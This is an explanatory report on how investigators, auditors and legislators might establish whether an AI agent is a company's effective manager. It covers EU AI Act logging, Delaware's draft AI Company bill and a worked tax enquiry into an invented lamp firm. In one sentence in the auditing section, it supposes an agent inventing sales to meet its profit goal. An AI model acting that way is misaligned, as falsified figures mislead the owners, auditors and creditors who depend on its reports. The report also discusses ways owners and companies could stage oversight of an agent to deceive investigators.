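| Drafts and board papers | Who added or removed an option | The company controls the timestamps | Copies that outsiders received |
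| Bank mandate and signing limits | Who could commit the company | They don't show who did | The bank's record of instructions |
| Standing instructions and their edit history | Whether a person steered the agent | People can also steer it through messages | The agent's full inputs, the contractor's emails and invoices |
| Agent log | What the agent received, produced and did | The agent's own software usually writes it | Bank, supplier and model provider records |
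| Permissions and credentials | What the agent could do and which account acted | People and agents may share an account | Login records from the bank or mail system |
| Approval event | Somebody allowed an action | It doesn't show what that person understood | A separate authorisation server, the directors' questions |
| Stated reasons | How the agent explained its choice | They may omit what influenced it | Reruns with the key fact changed |
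| Model version | Which model to use in a rerun | The company may not have logged every change | The provider's records |
| Payment record | When money moved and on whose authority | It doesn't show who chose the strategy | The payee's account, the contract |

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The duty hasn't started yet. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, an amendment moved the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

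Annex III lists managing workers as a use but not managing a company, so an agent that only drops product ranges and closes warehouses would probably fall outside the logging duty. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the worker category covers recruitment, promotion, dismissal, monitoring, and allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or traits. An agent that runs a whole business will usually do some of these things, as Luna did when it hired the staff of Andon Market.

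An agent's marketing can also bring it under the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Andon Labs advertises Pion as able to run any company, so Pion would seem to be high-risk if the lab offered it in the EU. The importer could also take on a provider's duties if it bought an agent to handle purchasing and then used it to decide whom to dismiss.

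The law firm Arthur Cox says the agent would still be high-risk even if a person approved each decision. Enzai, an AI governance company, reads the draft guidelines as assessing agents together, so dividing the work among several agents wouldn't avoid the high-risk category either.

Even where the Act applies, the logs it requires may not show who made a decision. They have to cover events that help to identify risks, detect major changes to the system and monitor how it runs. Only the logs of certain biometric identification systems have to identify the people who checked the results. A company's log of its agent's staffing decisions could therefore comply with the Act without naming anyone who approved them.

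The Act requires companies to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If the logs are on a software supplier's servers, the company might not control them. If the supplier counts as the system's provider, it has its own duty to keep the logs it controls.

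Technical standards may eventually specify in more detail what to log. Zhao reports that, as of September 2026, an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft and a European one was awaiting approval. American draft guidance on documenting AI covers models and datasets but leaves whole systems for later, so it has no set place to describe an approval step.

Six months is a very short time to keep records of who ran a company. In *Cogefin*, the tribunal upheld tax assessments going back to 1999, according to Devereux Chambers. If the importer deleted its agent's logs after six months, they would be gone before most tax inquiries had begun. Data protection law can lead companies to delete personal data sooner. *aiAuthZ* suggests a compromise in which the company makes the contents of old entries unreadable but keeps their fingerprints and the outcome of each request. An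 investigator could still prove that the system had allowed the agent to email the factory on 4 March, but could no longer read the email's contents in the log.

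## Laws that would make companies declare AI management

Investigators would have much less to reconstruct if companies declared that an AI agent was managing them, but company law currently gives companies no way to do so. Delaware requires every director to be human and Britain requires at least one human director, so a company that wants an agent to run it still has to name people as directors.

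### Why human-director rules encourage hiding

Suppose the furniture importer's owner wants an AI agent to set the company's strategy. The owner can't appoint the agent to the board, so two acquaintances become directors and agree to sign what it drafts. If their minutes recorded that the agent had decided everything, a liquidator could use them to show that the directors had neglected their duties. Minutes describing a thoughtful discussion would be much safer for the directors, so the company's papers will show people in charge whether or not they are.

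The rule still gives creditors and courts somebody to pursue, and the risk of being sued probably persuades some directors to read what they sign. But it regulates who holds the office, and when a company files its list of directors, nobody checks whether those people do the work.

It also covers only some companies. Many American businesses are limited liability companies (LLCs), which don't need a board. John Nay, who runs the AI company Norm Ai, co-wrote a 2023 essay arguing that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge, as he and Patibanda-Sanchez recall in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). A founder who relied on that argument would be taking a risk, since a court might disagree, and naming a human manager costs very little.

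Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further and bar AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers of a company. Idaho and Utah already have laws against recognising AI as a legal person. A ban on holding office would stop a company from giving an agent a title, but it wouldn't affect the importer's agent, which has none. The ban would mostly affect companies that are open about using AI managers, and it would give other companies another reason not to disclose them.

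### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware is considering the opposite approach, a form of company whose manager must be an AI agent. The idea came from the state's AI Commission, which set up a subcommittee after the legislature passed a resolution on the subject. According to the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025), the subcommittee was working on a regulatory sandbox to test AI agents and their use in corporate governance. A sandbox is a trial in which a regulator lifts some rules for a few companies and supervises them closely.

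*An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a 36-page draft bill of the Delaware General Assembly dated 2 June 2026, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. An AIC has one owner, called the member, and no board. The draft defines its manager as the AI agent that the member has designated to run the business. The company, not the agent, is the legal person. Ordinary Delaware corporations would still need human directors.

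To form an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), the owner files a certificate stating that an artificial intelligence agent manages the company's affairs and conducts its business (§ 81-201). The owner signs it under penalty of perjury and must correct it promptly on learning that it has become inaccurate. The company's name must include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation of it.

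The certificate gives the owner's name, the registered office and agent, and a reasonably detailed statement of the company's purpose, but it "may not include other information", so it can't identify the model that manages the company or the firm that built it. A summary of the AI agent's structure, abilities and training goes into the operating agreement, the private contract that governs the owner's relationship with the company. The draft doesn't require anyone to file this agreement. During the trial the owner would be another Delaware company, because the draft excludes individuals from applying. A supplier who looked up an AIC would learn that an AI manages it, but might not find any human's name except that of whoever signed the form.

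Each trial could last up to 24 months and involve any lawful business except banking. Applicants could ask for exemptions from particular state rules, but the agency responsible for a rule could refuse, and criminal and consumer protection laws would still apply. A committee including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice would decide whom to admit.

Before dealing with trading partners, an AIC would have to give them several facts, including the owner's name and registration number, the liability protections, the trial's end date and where to complain (§ 8008). It would also have to explain that Delaware doesn't endorse the product and that disputes go to the state's Court of Chancery. The list doesn't include a plain statement that an AI manages the company, so a trading partner would have to work that out from the name, the certificate or the description of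 the trial.

The draft also defines a "counterparty", or trading partner, as an entity, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. An AIC may test its product only with counterparties, so it apparently couldn't sell to ordinary shoppers, and a gift shop like Andon Market wouldn't qualify. This may be a drafting mistake, because other clauses cover consumer protection. If it is deliberate, the trial would show very little about how AI managers treat the public.

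### Signed records and presumed knowledge

The manager must document "any action" it takes in a signed record (§ 81-301), and so must the owner (§ 81-404). An investigator could in principle compare the two sets of records to see who did what. But the draft doesn't define an action, or require a record to include the time of an action, the reasons for it or the instructions behind it. If the owner types "I'd be happier without the northern warehouse" and the agent gives notice on the lease, the agent has clearly acted, but the owner could argue that the message was only an opinion, not an action.

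The rules on keeping records are more useful. A participant has to keep all business records about the trial for at least two years after it leaves the sandbox (§ 8010), including everything an AI agent "receives as input or creates as output". The owner's remark about the warehouse was an input, so the company would have to keep it even if the owner never signed a record of it. This could provide much better evidence of a person working through an agent than the logs the EU's AI Act requires, and the company would have to keep it for longer. But the company would hold the records itself, which makes them less reliable, and two years is short compared with a tax inquiry. The sandbox Act would also expire 36 months after it became law unless legislators extended it, and it has no clause on whether the duty to keep records would continue.

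The draft presumes that the agent and the company know any fact that the agent possesses, retains or can derive from its structure, abilities and training (§ 81-103). It also presumes that the agent intended its actions and the consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. These presumptions avoid arguments about whether software can know or intend anything. If an AIC's agent received a supplier's email about a faulty hinge and then sold the wardrobes to a hotel, the hotel could rely on the presumption that the company knew about the fault.

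"Can derive" is very broad when the manager is a language model trained on much of the internet. A company could be presumed to know an obscure fire-safety standard that its agent had never retrieved for the task. That presumption may be reasonable, since the company chose to let the model manage, but it holds an AIC to a higher standard than a human manager who has forgotten most of what she read.

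These presumptions settle what the agent knew and intended, but not whether it made the decision. They apply to an act that the agent "has taken or directed", and an agent can carry out an act that its owner chose. In the warehouse example, the agent would be presumed to have intended to end the lease, but the owner's intention would need separate proof.

### What the owner gets in return

The owner's main benefit is protection from the company's debts. The principal drafter, the Wilmington lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that this is the incentive to join and compared it to the protection any LLC gives. The draft protects owners more than that comparison suggests. A court can sometimes make a company's owner pay its debts if the company was merely the owner's instrument. Under § 81-303, an AIC's owner isn't liable solely on that ground, or under the law of agency,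 as long as the company was adequately capitalised when the disputed act took place.

Adequate capital means that the company can continue as a going concern, has enough capital for its type of business and can pay its debts as they fall due. It must also hold cash, or securities almost as liquid, at least equal to a minimum that the Secretary of State sets. Its total assets must exceed its liabilities plus that minimum. Suppose the minimum is $200,000, and an AIC has assets of $1 million and debts of $700,000. It meets the last condition because its assets exceed the $900,000 threshold. If a hotel then brings a $150,000 claim that has to count as a liability, the threshold rises to $1,050,000 and the owner has to add more than $50,000.

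The test applies at the time of the act, so if an AIC is well funded when its agent makes a $5 million mistake, the owner keeps the protection even if the company is insolvent days later. However, § 81-402 requires the owner to contribute whatever is needed to keep the company adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce that duty. Read literally, this might make the owner cover the $5 million. Under another clause, an owner isn't liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely for being the owner. A court would have to reconcile these clauses, and its decision could leave the owner with generous protection or almost none.

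Despite this protection, the owner is liable for using the company to commit fraud or a wilful violation of law, and for knowingly or carelessly allowing business outside its stated purpose. Other laws can also make the owner liable for their own conduct. But proof that the owner secretly made all the decisions would no longer be enough by itself to make the owner liable, so creditors would lose one of their main reasons to pay for an investigation into who was managing the company. Failing to observe formalities isn't enough by itself either, and a court could treat the signed records as a formality.

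### Whether anyone checks that the agent manages

The draft does not make anyone responsible for verifying that the agent, rather than the owner, runs the company, but a few clauses could help a determined official.

The most promising provision is the definition of an AI agent, which must make autonomous decisions and act "without routine human supervision or intervention". If the importer became an AIC and its owner rewrote the agent's instructions every Monday to get a particular result, an official could argue that the software no longer met the definition. The company would then have no manager, and a court can dissolve an AIC that has had no AI agent for 30 days. But the official would first have to discover the rewrites, and an inquiry that checked only whether an agent was installed would miss them.

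The Secretary of State, or someone the Secretary appoints, can audit a participant's records on request. An auditor could search the agent's inputs for instructions from the owner or the owner's contractors and check whether each has a matching signed record. Many unrecorded instructions about leases and loans would be good evidence that a person was in charge. But the draft makes audits optional and doesn't specify what an auditor should look for. The risk of prosecution for perjury would deter some false certificates, but an owner could overrule the agent on everything important and still sincerely believe that it was managing the company.

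Even an auditor would have to decide what "manage" means. The owner of an AIC chooses the agent and can change its training, provides the capital, writes and amends the company's purpose, and can dissolve the company at will. An owner who used these powers actively could make most of the strategic decisions and leave the agent to buy stock and answer emails, as Andon Labs did with its shop. The certificate might still count as accurate, because the agent would be conducting the business. Nay and his co-author, Delaware Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, describe an AIC as having its "day-to-day affairs" managed by an AI. If that is what the declaration means, it doesn't identify the company's effective manager.

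Outsiders would find this hard to check from the state's files. Records that participants submit would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, though officials could share them with other agencies, foreign regulators or a grand jury. If an inspection found that an owner had been managing an AIC, creditors might never learn of it. The committee would have to publish a final report, but interim reports on the trials would be optional. Confidentiality protects trade secrets, and companies might refuse to join without it, but the state could publish whether each company's agent had passed an audit without revealing those secrets.

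### Supporters, critics and a congressional inquiry

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that autonomous businesses are coming whether or not the law provides for them, and that a legal form makes an agent's conduct visible and gives anyone the agent harms a "defined target". They expect such businesses to move offshore or onto anonymous networks if the law offers no such form. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee behind the draft, told its June meeting that Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to trading platforms, and that nobody was clearly accountable when agents' transactions went wrong.

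The "defined target" argument is convincing for an agent that trades with no company behind it, but much weaker for one inside an ordinary company, because creditors can already sue that company. For those creditors, an AIC would add minimum capital, better records and a warning, which may be worth having. Nobody has yet shown that agents would go offshore if AICs didn't exist, and people who prefer anonymity seem unlikely to accept audits in Delaware.

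Both writers also have an interest in the scheme. Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership that is developing the framework for companies to use AICs. Taxes and fees on companies bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000. Spotlight Delaware reports that Patibanda-Sanchez called a new type of entity "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". As Secretary of State, she would also chair the admissions committee, set the minimum capital and oversee the audits, so one of the main promoters of AICs would be responsible for finding fault with them.

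Critics have concentrated on liability. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the owner's protection seemed too generous and lacked a developed justification, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The capital rules answer part of this criticism, but the draft lets the Secretary of State set the minimum. If it were $10,000, an owner could satisfy that part of the test with little money.

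On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. His committee's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, announced an investigation into "Potential for Harm, Lack of Transparency" in the plan. TechSpot reports that he warned it could lead to federal legislation restricting state action on AI, and that Meyer's office was reviewing the letter.

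*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the bill was still an unintroduced draft on 19 November 2026. Cyndie Romer, a state representative on the subcommittee, has said that legislators won't consider it until 2027. The bill would need a three-fifths vote in each house because it imposes a tax and fees. Any part of the draft could change before then, including the definitions that matter most for identifying a manager.

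### Wyoming's smart contracts and the A-corp

Quinn notes that several states already recognise businesses that run partly on blockchain software. Wyoming's law on decentralised autonomous organisations, as passed in 2021, let a company register as "algorithmically managed". The manager is then a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that carries out fixed rules, such as releasing a payment once enough members have voted for it. The company had to file a public identifier for the contract, and the contract had to be upgradable.

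The identifier lets anyone look up the contract on a public blockchain and see which payments it made, without asking the company for its logs. Delaware's certificate wouldn't allow this. The identifier works because a smart contract follows rules that people can read in advance. An identifier for a language model would show which model was managing the company, but not why it closed a warehouse. Because the contract must be upgradable, somebody may also have the power to rewrite it and could manage the company through it, as the contractor in Sydney could through the importer's agent.

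The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose an "A-corp", or algorithmic corporation. Humans would own it, an AI would run it, and a digital certificate would tie each of the AI's actions to the company. Delaware's draft would require an AIC to file one declaration when it is formed and to warn its trading partners, whereas an A-corp would identify itself with every action. If suppliers refused to deal with agents that lacked a certificate, companies would have a commercial reason to get one.

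Certificates like these identify the company responsible for an agent's act, which is otherwise hard to do when one person can run thousands of copies of an agent. But like other identifiers for agents, they don't show who chose the act.

### Companies that would not declare

Delaware's draft offers a new legal form to those who want it, but doesn't require any existing company to declare anything. The importer's owner would compare the new form with having two obliging directors.

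| | Ordinary Delaware corporation with nominal directors | AIC under the June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who appears to manage it | People | An AI agent |
| Minimum capital | None | An amount set by the Secretary of State |
| Customers | Anyone | Apparently only other entities |
| Warnings to trading partners | None about AI management | Required before any dealings |
| State access to the agent's inputs and outputs | Only through an investigation or lawsuit | On request |
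| How long it can operate | Indefinitely | Up to 24 months in the trial |
| Owner's protection from debts | Strong, but a court may look behind a company that was only the owner's instrument | Similar, and stronger on that point if the company is adequately capitalised |

Most owners would choose the ordinary corporation, which is cheaper, lasts longer and attracts less attention. An AIC would suit a startup that wants publicity, one that needs an exemption from a particular Delaware rule, or one with enough at stake to value the extra protection. Those companies would probably have been fairly open about their agents anyway. The trial could therefore produce good data on willing participants and almost none on companies that hide their AI managers.

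A compulsory declaration would reach more companies, but many would fill it in wrongly without lying. Directors who sign everything an agent drafts may tick "no" when a form asks whether an AI manages the company, like the employers who thought their managers, and not the scoring software, were choosing between job applicants. Even judges disagree about how much thought a director has to give a proposal, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the answer was false.

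A form would be harder to get wrong if it required facts, such as which AI systems can sign contracts or move money, up to what amount, who can change their instructions, and how many of their proposals the board rejected last year. A company could check each answer against its own records, and an auditor could check it against the bank's. Such a form would burden thousands of small firms whose AI agents only reorder office supplies, but a threshold, such as the power to commit more than a tenth of a company's assets, would exempt most of them.

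### People who hide behind a declared AI

Once a company has declared an AI manager, people have a reason to assume that the AI makes its decisions. An owner could use that assumption to hide responsibility for something unpopular, such as dismissing a troublesome worker or paying one creditor ahead of another. The owner could suggest the action to the agent, let the agent carry it out and sign the record, and later blame the agent. In *Bywater*, Vanda Gould needed Peter Borgas and paperwork from Switzerland to make it look as though someone else was in charge. An AIC's owner would already have a certificate, filed with the state, that named the agent as manager.

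An agent is in some ways a worse cover for an owner than a human nominee. It can't decide to protect its owner in court, and the draft requires its inputs to be kept for two years. But an owner can avoid leaving an obvious instruction by choosing a model that tends to favour paying large creditors early, or by training one to do so, which would have much the same effect as an order. The draft lets owners change an agent's training without amending the operating agreement unless the summary in the agreement becomes incorrect.

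The draft could make this harder with two fairly small additions. It could require the owner to deposit every change to the agent's instructions and training with someone outside the company before the change took effect, and require auditors to rerun a sample of important decisions without the owner's messages. The declaration would look more credible if the agent still closed the warehouse in the rerun. If it kept the warehouse open, the auditor would know which message to ask the owner about.

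## A worked investigation of one company

Investigators are usually looking for unpaid tax, errors in the accounts or money for creditors, and they stop once they have what they need. They seldom set out to learn whether an AI runs the company. The powers described below are British, and other countries' rules differ in detail.

| Investigator | What it wants to know | Main powers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
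| Tax authority | Where the company is resident | Can require documents and information from the company, and often from its bank and advisers | Can't force anyone to attend an interview in an ordinary civil enquiry |
| Statutory auditor | Whether the accounts are true and fair | Can see the books at any time and require explanations from directors and staff | Has little power over outsiders |
| Financial supervisor | Whether a bank, insurer or investment firm is well run | Can demand information and require an independent expert's report at the firm's expense | Covers only the firms it regulates |
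| Liquidator | Why the company failed and who should pay | Takes over the company's records and can ask a court to question directors and others | Arrives only when the company is closing |
| Litigant | Whatever the claim depends on | Can ask a court to order the other side to disclose documents | Gets only what is relevant to the dispute |

A liquidator can question people most thoroughly, but by the time one is appointed, the agent may have stopped running and its supplier may have deleted the logs. A tax authority can act while the company is still trading. HMRC says in its manual that meeting a company's managers and reviewing their records and correspondence is "essential to a thorough examination", but it can meet the managers only if they agree. If the records are abroad, HMRC may also need help from the tax authority there.

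### What auditors have to find out

Auditors visit every year, so they may well be the first outsiders to notice that an AI agent is in charge. Many countries use standards written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). One of these standards, ISA 315, requires auditors to understand a company's ownership, governance and business model, including how far the business depends on technology. It also requires them to understand how "those charged with governance", usually the board, oversee the managers.

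The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) covers fraud and applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. It requires auditors to assume that every company is at risk of management override, in which managers use their position to get around controls, for example by ordering a false entry in the accounts. Auditors must test accounting entries, review last year's estimates, and ask whether large or unusual transactions make business sense. If people at the company give inconsistent answers, the auditors have to find out why.

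These routine questions could expose an AI manager. An auditor who asks why the company bought a competitor may hear three different reasons from three directors, or a suggestion to ask the agent. But the standard assumes that any wrongdoer is human, because it defines fraud as an intentional act by "one or more individuals" that involves deception. An agent that invented sales to meet its profit goal wouldn't fit this definition unless a person was also deceiving somebody. The auditor would still have to deal with the false sales, because an audit covers errors as well as fraud. An agent that can propose transactions and enter them in the accounts can get around controls much as a manager can, so auditors would be wise to test for that too.

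The standard's reporting rules have a similar weakness. An auditor who suspects the managers of fraud has to tell those charged with governance. If the directors sign whatever the agent drafts, the warning goes to people who may not read it, or who may ask the agent to summarise it.

None of these duties requires the auditor to certify who manages the company. The auditor gives an opinion on the accounts and, under the IAASB standard, doesn't make a legal determination of whether fraud has occurred. An auditor who found an AI agent in charge would probably report a weakness in the company's controls and trust the directors' written assurances less. A clean audit report is therefore not evidence that the directors make the decisions.

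### What audit regulators have published on AI

Most recent guidance concerns auditors' own use of AI. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, is for the teams that build tools inside audit firms. Under its definition, the "human in the loop" of an agentic system may set the initial goal and review the system's work at particular points. A founder who wrote an agent's goals once and three directors who click "approve" could arguably satisfy that wording, so an auditor shouldn't be much reassured to find "human in the loop" in a company's AI policy.

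Auditors have less guidance on their clients' AI. The IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) records that auditors want clearer instructions on how to respond to the technology their clients use. It cites a survey in which one in three audit partners said companies in their main industry were using AI in financial reporting or planning to. In August 2026 the IAASB (2026) proposed changes to three standards on evidence and risk, but chose general principles over rules for particular technologies. The consultation closes on 15 December 2026. In the United States, the audit regulator's latest amendments on technology don't specifically cover AI, according to CalCPA, a professional body for accountants.

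*Impact of AI on Auditors* (2025), a non-binding publication from Australia's auditing standard-setter, the AUASB, deals more directly with clients. If a software supplier won't reveal the logic and data behind a client's figures, and the auditor can't check the figures another way, the auditor may have to report a limitation on the audit. The AUASB also warns that companies could use AI to fabricate third-party documents, which gives auditors a good reason to contact those third parties directly.

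COSO, an American group whose internal control framework is widely used, has advice for companies. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (Emett, 2026) recommends giving every AI tool a named owner and controlling changes to its prompts as strictly as changes to other important settings. A company that did this would have a reliable history of its agent's goals, which would help an investigator a lot. No audit regulator appears to have published guidance on what to do when an agent makes a client's strategic decisions.

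### An invented lamp company

Tarn Lighting is an invented company that sells lamps to hotels. Its founder registered it in Jersey, where its three directors live, and its warehouse and 30 staff are in Rotterdam. The founder lives in Leeds, England, and owns all the shares but isn't a director. Two years ago he wrote three goals for an AI agent: increase profit over five years, keep six months' costs in cash and obey the law. He hasn't changed them since.

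Last year the agent made 240 recorded decisions, and the directors approved all 12 that were strategic. Each of those came with a 60-page paper, and the board software shows that the directors spent a median of four minutes on each one. The owner lives in Britain, which could tax all of Tarn's profits if he managed the company from there, so HMRC opens an enquiry and the company cooperates.

The HMRC inspector first makes her own list of strategic decisions, because the company may have mislabelled them. She reads all 240 decisions and agrees that 12 concern Tarn's direction, major assets, financing or leadership. She also checks whether the other 228 add up to a strategic change and concludes that they don't, because prices hardly moved and stock orders followed sales. Then she searches the contracts and bank statements for strategic decisions that never went through the agent, and finds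 none. If the directors had made 20 such decisions themselves, the agent's 12 would have been a minority.

Next she traces each decision to the earliest record of the idea and compares that with what the directors later told her.

| Strategic decisions | Where the idea first appears | What the directors could explain | Who probably settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, including dropping outdoor lamps and dismissing the head of sales | The agent's own analysis | Very little | The agent |
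| Two, including expanding into Germany | An employee's email | Very little | The agent |
| A €2 million bank loan | The agent's own analysis | One director knew the terms and the risks | The board |
| A five-year supply contract | Unknown, because three days of logs are missing | Very little | Unknown |

The decision to expand into Germany still counts as the agent's. The head of sales had suggested expanding into Germany, Austria or Denmark, but the agent chose among them.

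### Interviews without papers

The inspector meets the directors one at a time, without their papers, and asks them to explain each decision and what would have made them refuse. The first director, a retired hotelier, thinks Tarn opened a showroom in Germany, but it signed up a distributor there. The second, a lawyer, remembers checking that every proposal was legal. The third, an accountant, spent 55 minutes on the loan paper and can explain the clause that lets the bank demand its money back if profits fall, but she knows little about the other decisions.

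Some of these decisions are ten months old, so the directors may have forgotten them. To check, the inspector asks the same questions about the replacement of the company's auditor nine months ago, a decision the directors undoubtedly made themselves. All three remember the candidates, the fees and why they turned down the cheapest. So poor memory probably doesn't explain how little they know about Germany.

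HMRC's manual suggests asking whether directors have the standing and expertise to act on their own authority. Tarn's directors do, so they don't look like what the manual calls "stooge" directors, whom a company recruits only to give the appearance of control. This helps the company's case slightly, but directors who are able to make decisions may still not have made them.

The warehouse manager in Rotterdam has never contacted a director. When he needs permission for something, he asks the agent.

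The inspector then compares the company's records with those held by other people. The German distributor has the agent's acceptance of the deal, dated two days before the board approved it. The agent also acted before approval on three more of the ten decisions in its column. It waited for approval on the other six, so the directors could have stopped it. Her case on those six is weaker and depends on the reading times and the interviews.

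### Other explanations for the same records

The directors might have read the papers somewhere else. The lawyer received three of them by email two days early, so the software's timings for those three are useless. The inspector finds no other copies. The directors also held a monthly call of about 20 minutes, but all three directors say separately that they talked about sales.

The inspector checks whether the founder was working through the agent. The agent's instructions have only one version, and the founder's 14 messages to it last year all asked for sales figures. The inspector also reads the staff's messages to the agent, in case the founder was passing instructions through one of them, and finds no sign of this.

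The founder's original goals might have already determined the decisions. To test this, she has the agent repeat the expansion decision 20 times with the same goals and data. It chooses Germany 13 times, Austria five times and no new country twice, so the goals did not determine the choice. If it had chosen Germany all 20 times, the result would have been harder to interpret, because either the goals or market conditions could have produced it.

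Finally, the directors might have approved everything because the agent gives good advice. The 12 approvals alone can't rule this out, but the directors can't have judged the German deal to be good advice if they didn't know what it was. A planted proposal would be less useful here, because directors are likely to read more carefully than usual during a tax enquiry.

### A graded finding

The inspector's conclusion depends on three claims. She is 95% sure that the directors didn't make most of the strategic decisions. If they didn't, she is 90% sure that the agent made them, as its log records. If it did, she is 85% sure that nobody was secretly steering it. These percentages are judgements, but they put the chance that all three claims are true at 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85, or about 73%, which is lower than her confidence in any one of them.

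She therefore finds that the agent was probably Tarn's effective manager. It probably made ten of the strategic decisions, the board probably made one, and she can't tell who made the remaining one. Civil courts in Britain require a claim to be more likely than not, so 73% would be enough there, but far too low for a criminal conviction. The first claim is much better supported than the combined finding, and a creditor who sued the directors for neglecting their duties might not need the other two.

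### Three legal tests, three results

HMRC would probably fail to show that Tarn is resident in Britain. The inspector has good evidence that the directors weren't in control in Jersey, because, like Trapman at Laerstate, they often didn't know what they were approving. But she also needs to show that someone managed the company from Britain, and the founder did almost nothing. A tribunal would probably leave Tarn resident in Jersey, where it is registered. An inspector with less time could have closed the enquiry once she had ruled out the founder, without learning anything about the agent.

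Nobody would be a shadow director under the British definition, because the agent isn't a person and the founder wrote only one set of goals, two years ago, which doesn't amount to a habit of giving directions. The three directors keep all their duties, and their approval of papers they hadn't read is evidence that they neglected those duties.

The data protection test gives a different result because the dismissed head of sales worked in Rotterdam and so had rights under the GDPR. The agent had scored the managers' performance and recommended the dismissal, and each director approved it in under three minutes. A court could well find that their approval was a token gesture and that the decision was automated. The test doesn't apply to the other 11 decisions because none involved evaluating an individual.

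The results differ because the residence test must identify a country, the shadow director test must identify a person, and the data protection test must identify a decision about an individual. None of them determines who managed Tarn over the whole year.

### Changing one fact at a time

| Change | Who manages Tarn | Residence | Shadow director | Was the dismissal automated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
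| None | Probably the agent | Probably Jersey, by default | Nobody | Probably |
| The founder rewrites the goals every month | Probably the founder, if the rewrites settle the decisions | Probably Britain | Probably the founder | Not if he chose it |
| A director blocks an acquisition | Partly the board and partly the agent | Jersey, on better evidence | Nobody | Probably |
| The agent controls only prices | The board | Jersey | Nobody | No, the directors made it |

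The founder's monthly rewrites of the agent's goals matter only if they change what the company does. He might just be telling the agent to write shorter emails. The inspector can test this by rerunning June's decision with May's goals. If the agent keeps outdoor lamps under the old goals and drops them under the new ones, the founder's edit probably caused the decision. He would then be managing Tarn from Leeds through the agent.

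The founder might also have steered only the four biggest decisions and left the rest to the agent. HMRC could still have a case without proving that he made every decision, because courts have accepted that a company can in exceptional cases be resident in two countries. In its manual, HMRC takes the view that a company is "arguably resident here" if part of its management and control takes place in Britain.

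In the third version, the accountant spends two hours on a proposal to buy a rival, concludes that the price is too high and refuses. The override rate rises from zero to one in 12. This understates the change, because an acquisition may matter more than the other 11 decisions together, and because the refusal shows that a director can stop the agent. But it doesn't show that anyone examined the proposals that took four minutes.

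The inspector should also ask why the accountant refused and what happened next. If she refused only because she disliked the rival's owner, the refusal is weaker evidence of a proper review, though it was still her decision. If the agent bought the rival's stock and hired its staff a month later, the refusal achieved very little.

In the last version, the agent sets prices and the directors make the 12 strategic decisions themselves. The board is then Tarn's effective manager, unless the price changes together amount to a strategic decision.

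### Two ways to be wrong

An investigator can blame an agent for decisions that people made. This could have happened at Tarn if the inspector had relied on the four-minute median and the directors had really discussed every paper over dinner. The mistake would be unfair to a careful board, and dangerous if somebody was directing the agent, because the investigator would stop looking for that person.

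The opposite mistake is to credit the directors with decisions the agent made. Detailed minutes and a confident chairman could easily lead an investigator to make it. Lenders and customers would go on believing that people were checking the company's plans, and nobody would have a reason to start checking them.

False accusations would be common if a regulator screened large numbers of companies. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents manage 20 out of 1,000 companies that use them, and that a quick test based on reading times and approval rates is right 90% of the time for both kinds of company. The test would correctly flag 18 of the 20, but it would also flag 98 of the other 980, so fewer than one in six flagged companies would have an AI manager. A regulator could use the test to choose which companies to look at more closely, but shouldn't punish anyone based on the result.

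Which of the two errors is preferable depends on the decision being made. An auditor deciding whether to ask a few more questions should tolerate many false alarms, because each takes only an hour or two, while a court deciding whether to make a director pay creditors should tolerate very few.

### Reasons to hide an AI manager

Directors may hide an agent's role to avoid being sued, and companies may hide it for fear of losing customers, insurance or a bank loan. Some companies also have a tax reason, because an overseas board that appears to make the decisions protects them from questions about who else might be making them. HMRC lists circumstances in which it won't usually challenge a company's claim to be resident abroad, but in *INTM120150* it reserves the right to look into arrangements that create "the form of compliance without the substance".

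Most of the measurements in this case would be easy to fake. A director can leave a paper open on her screen during lunch. The company can also tell its agent to include one poor proposal every quarter for the board to reject, which would give Tarn an override rate of four in 16, or 25%. An investigator can check how the agent rated the rejected proposals, and whether it still makes them without that instruction. Auditors have some protection against staging, because the IAASB's fraud standard requires them to make part of their work unpredictable. They could, for instance, ask a director about last month's decisions without warning.

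Directors can also mislead an investigator while believing what they say, as in *Cogefin*. According to S&W, the tribunal in that case blamed poor governance, a lack of expertise and too much reliance on one man.

### Reasons to invent one

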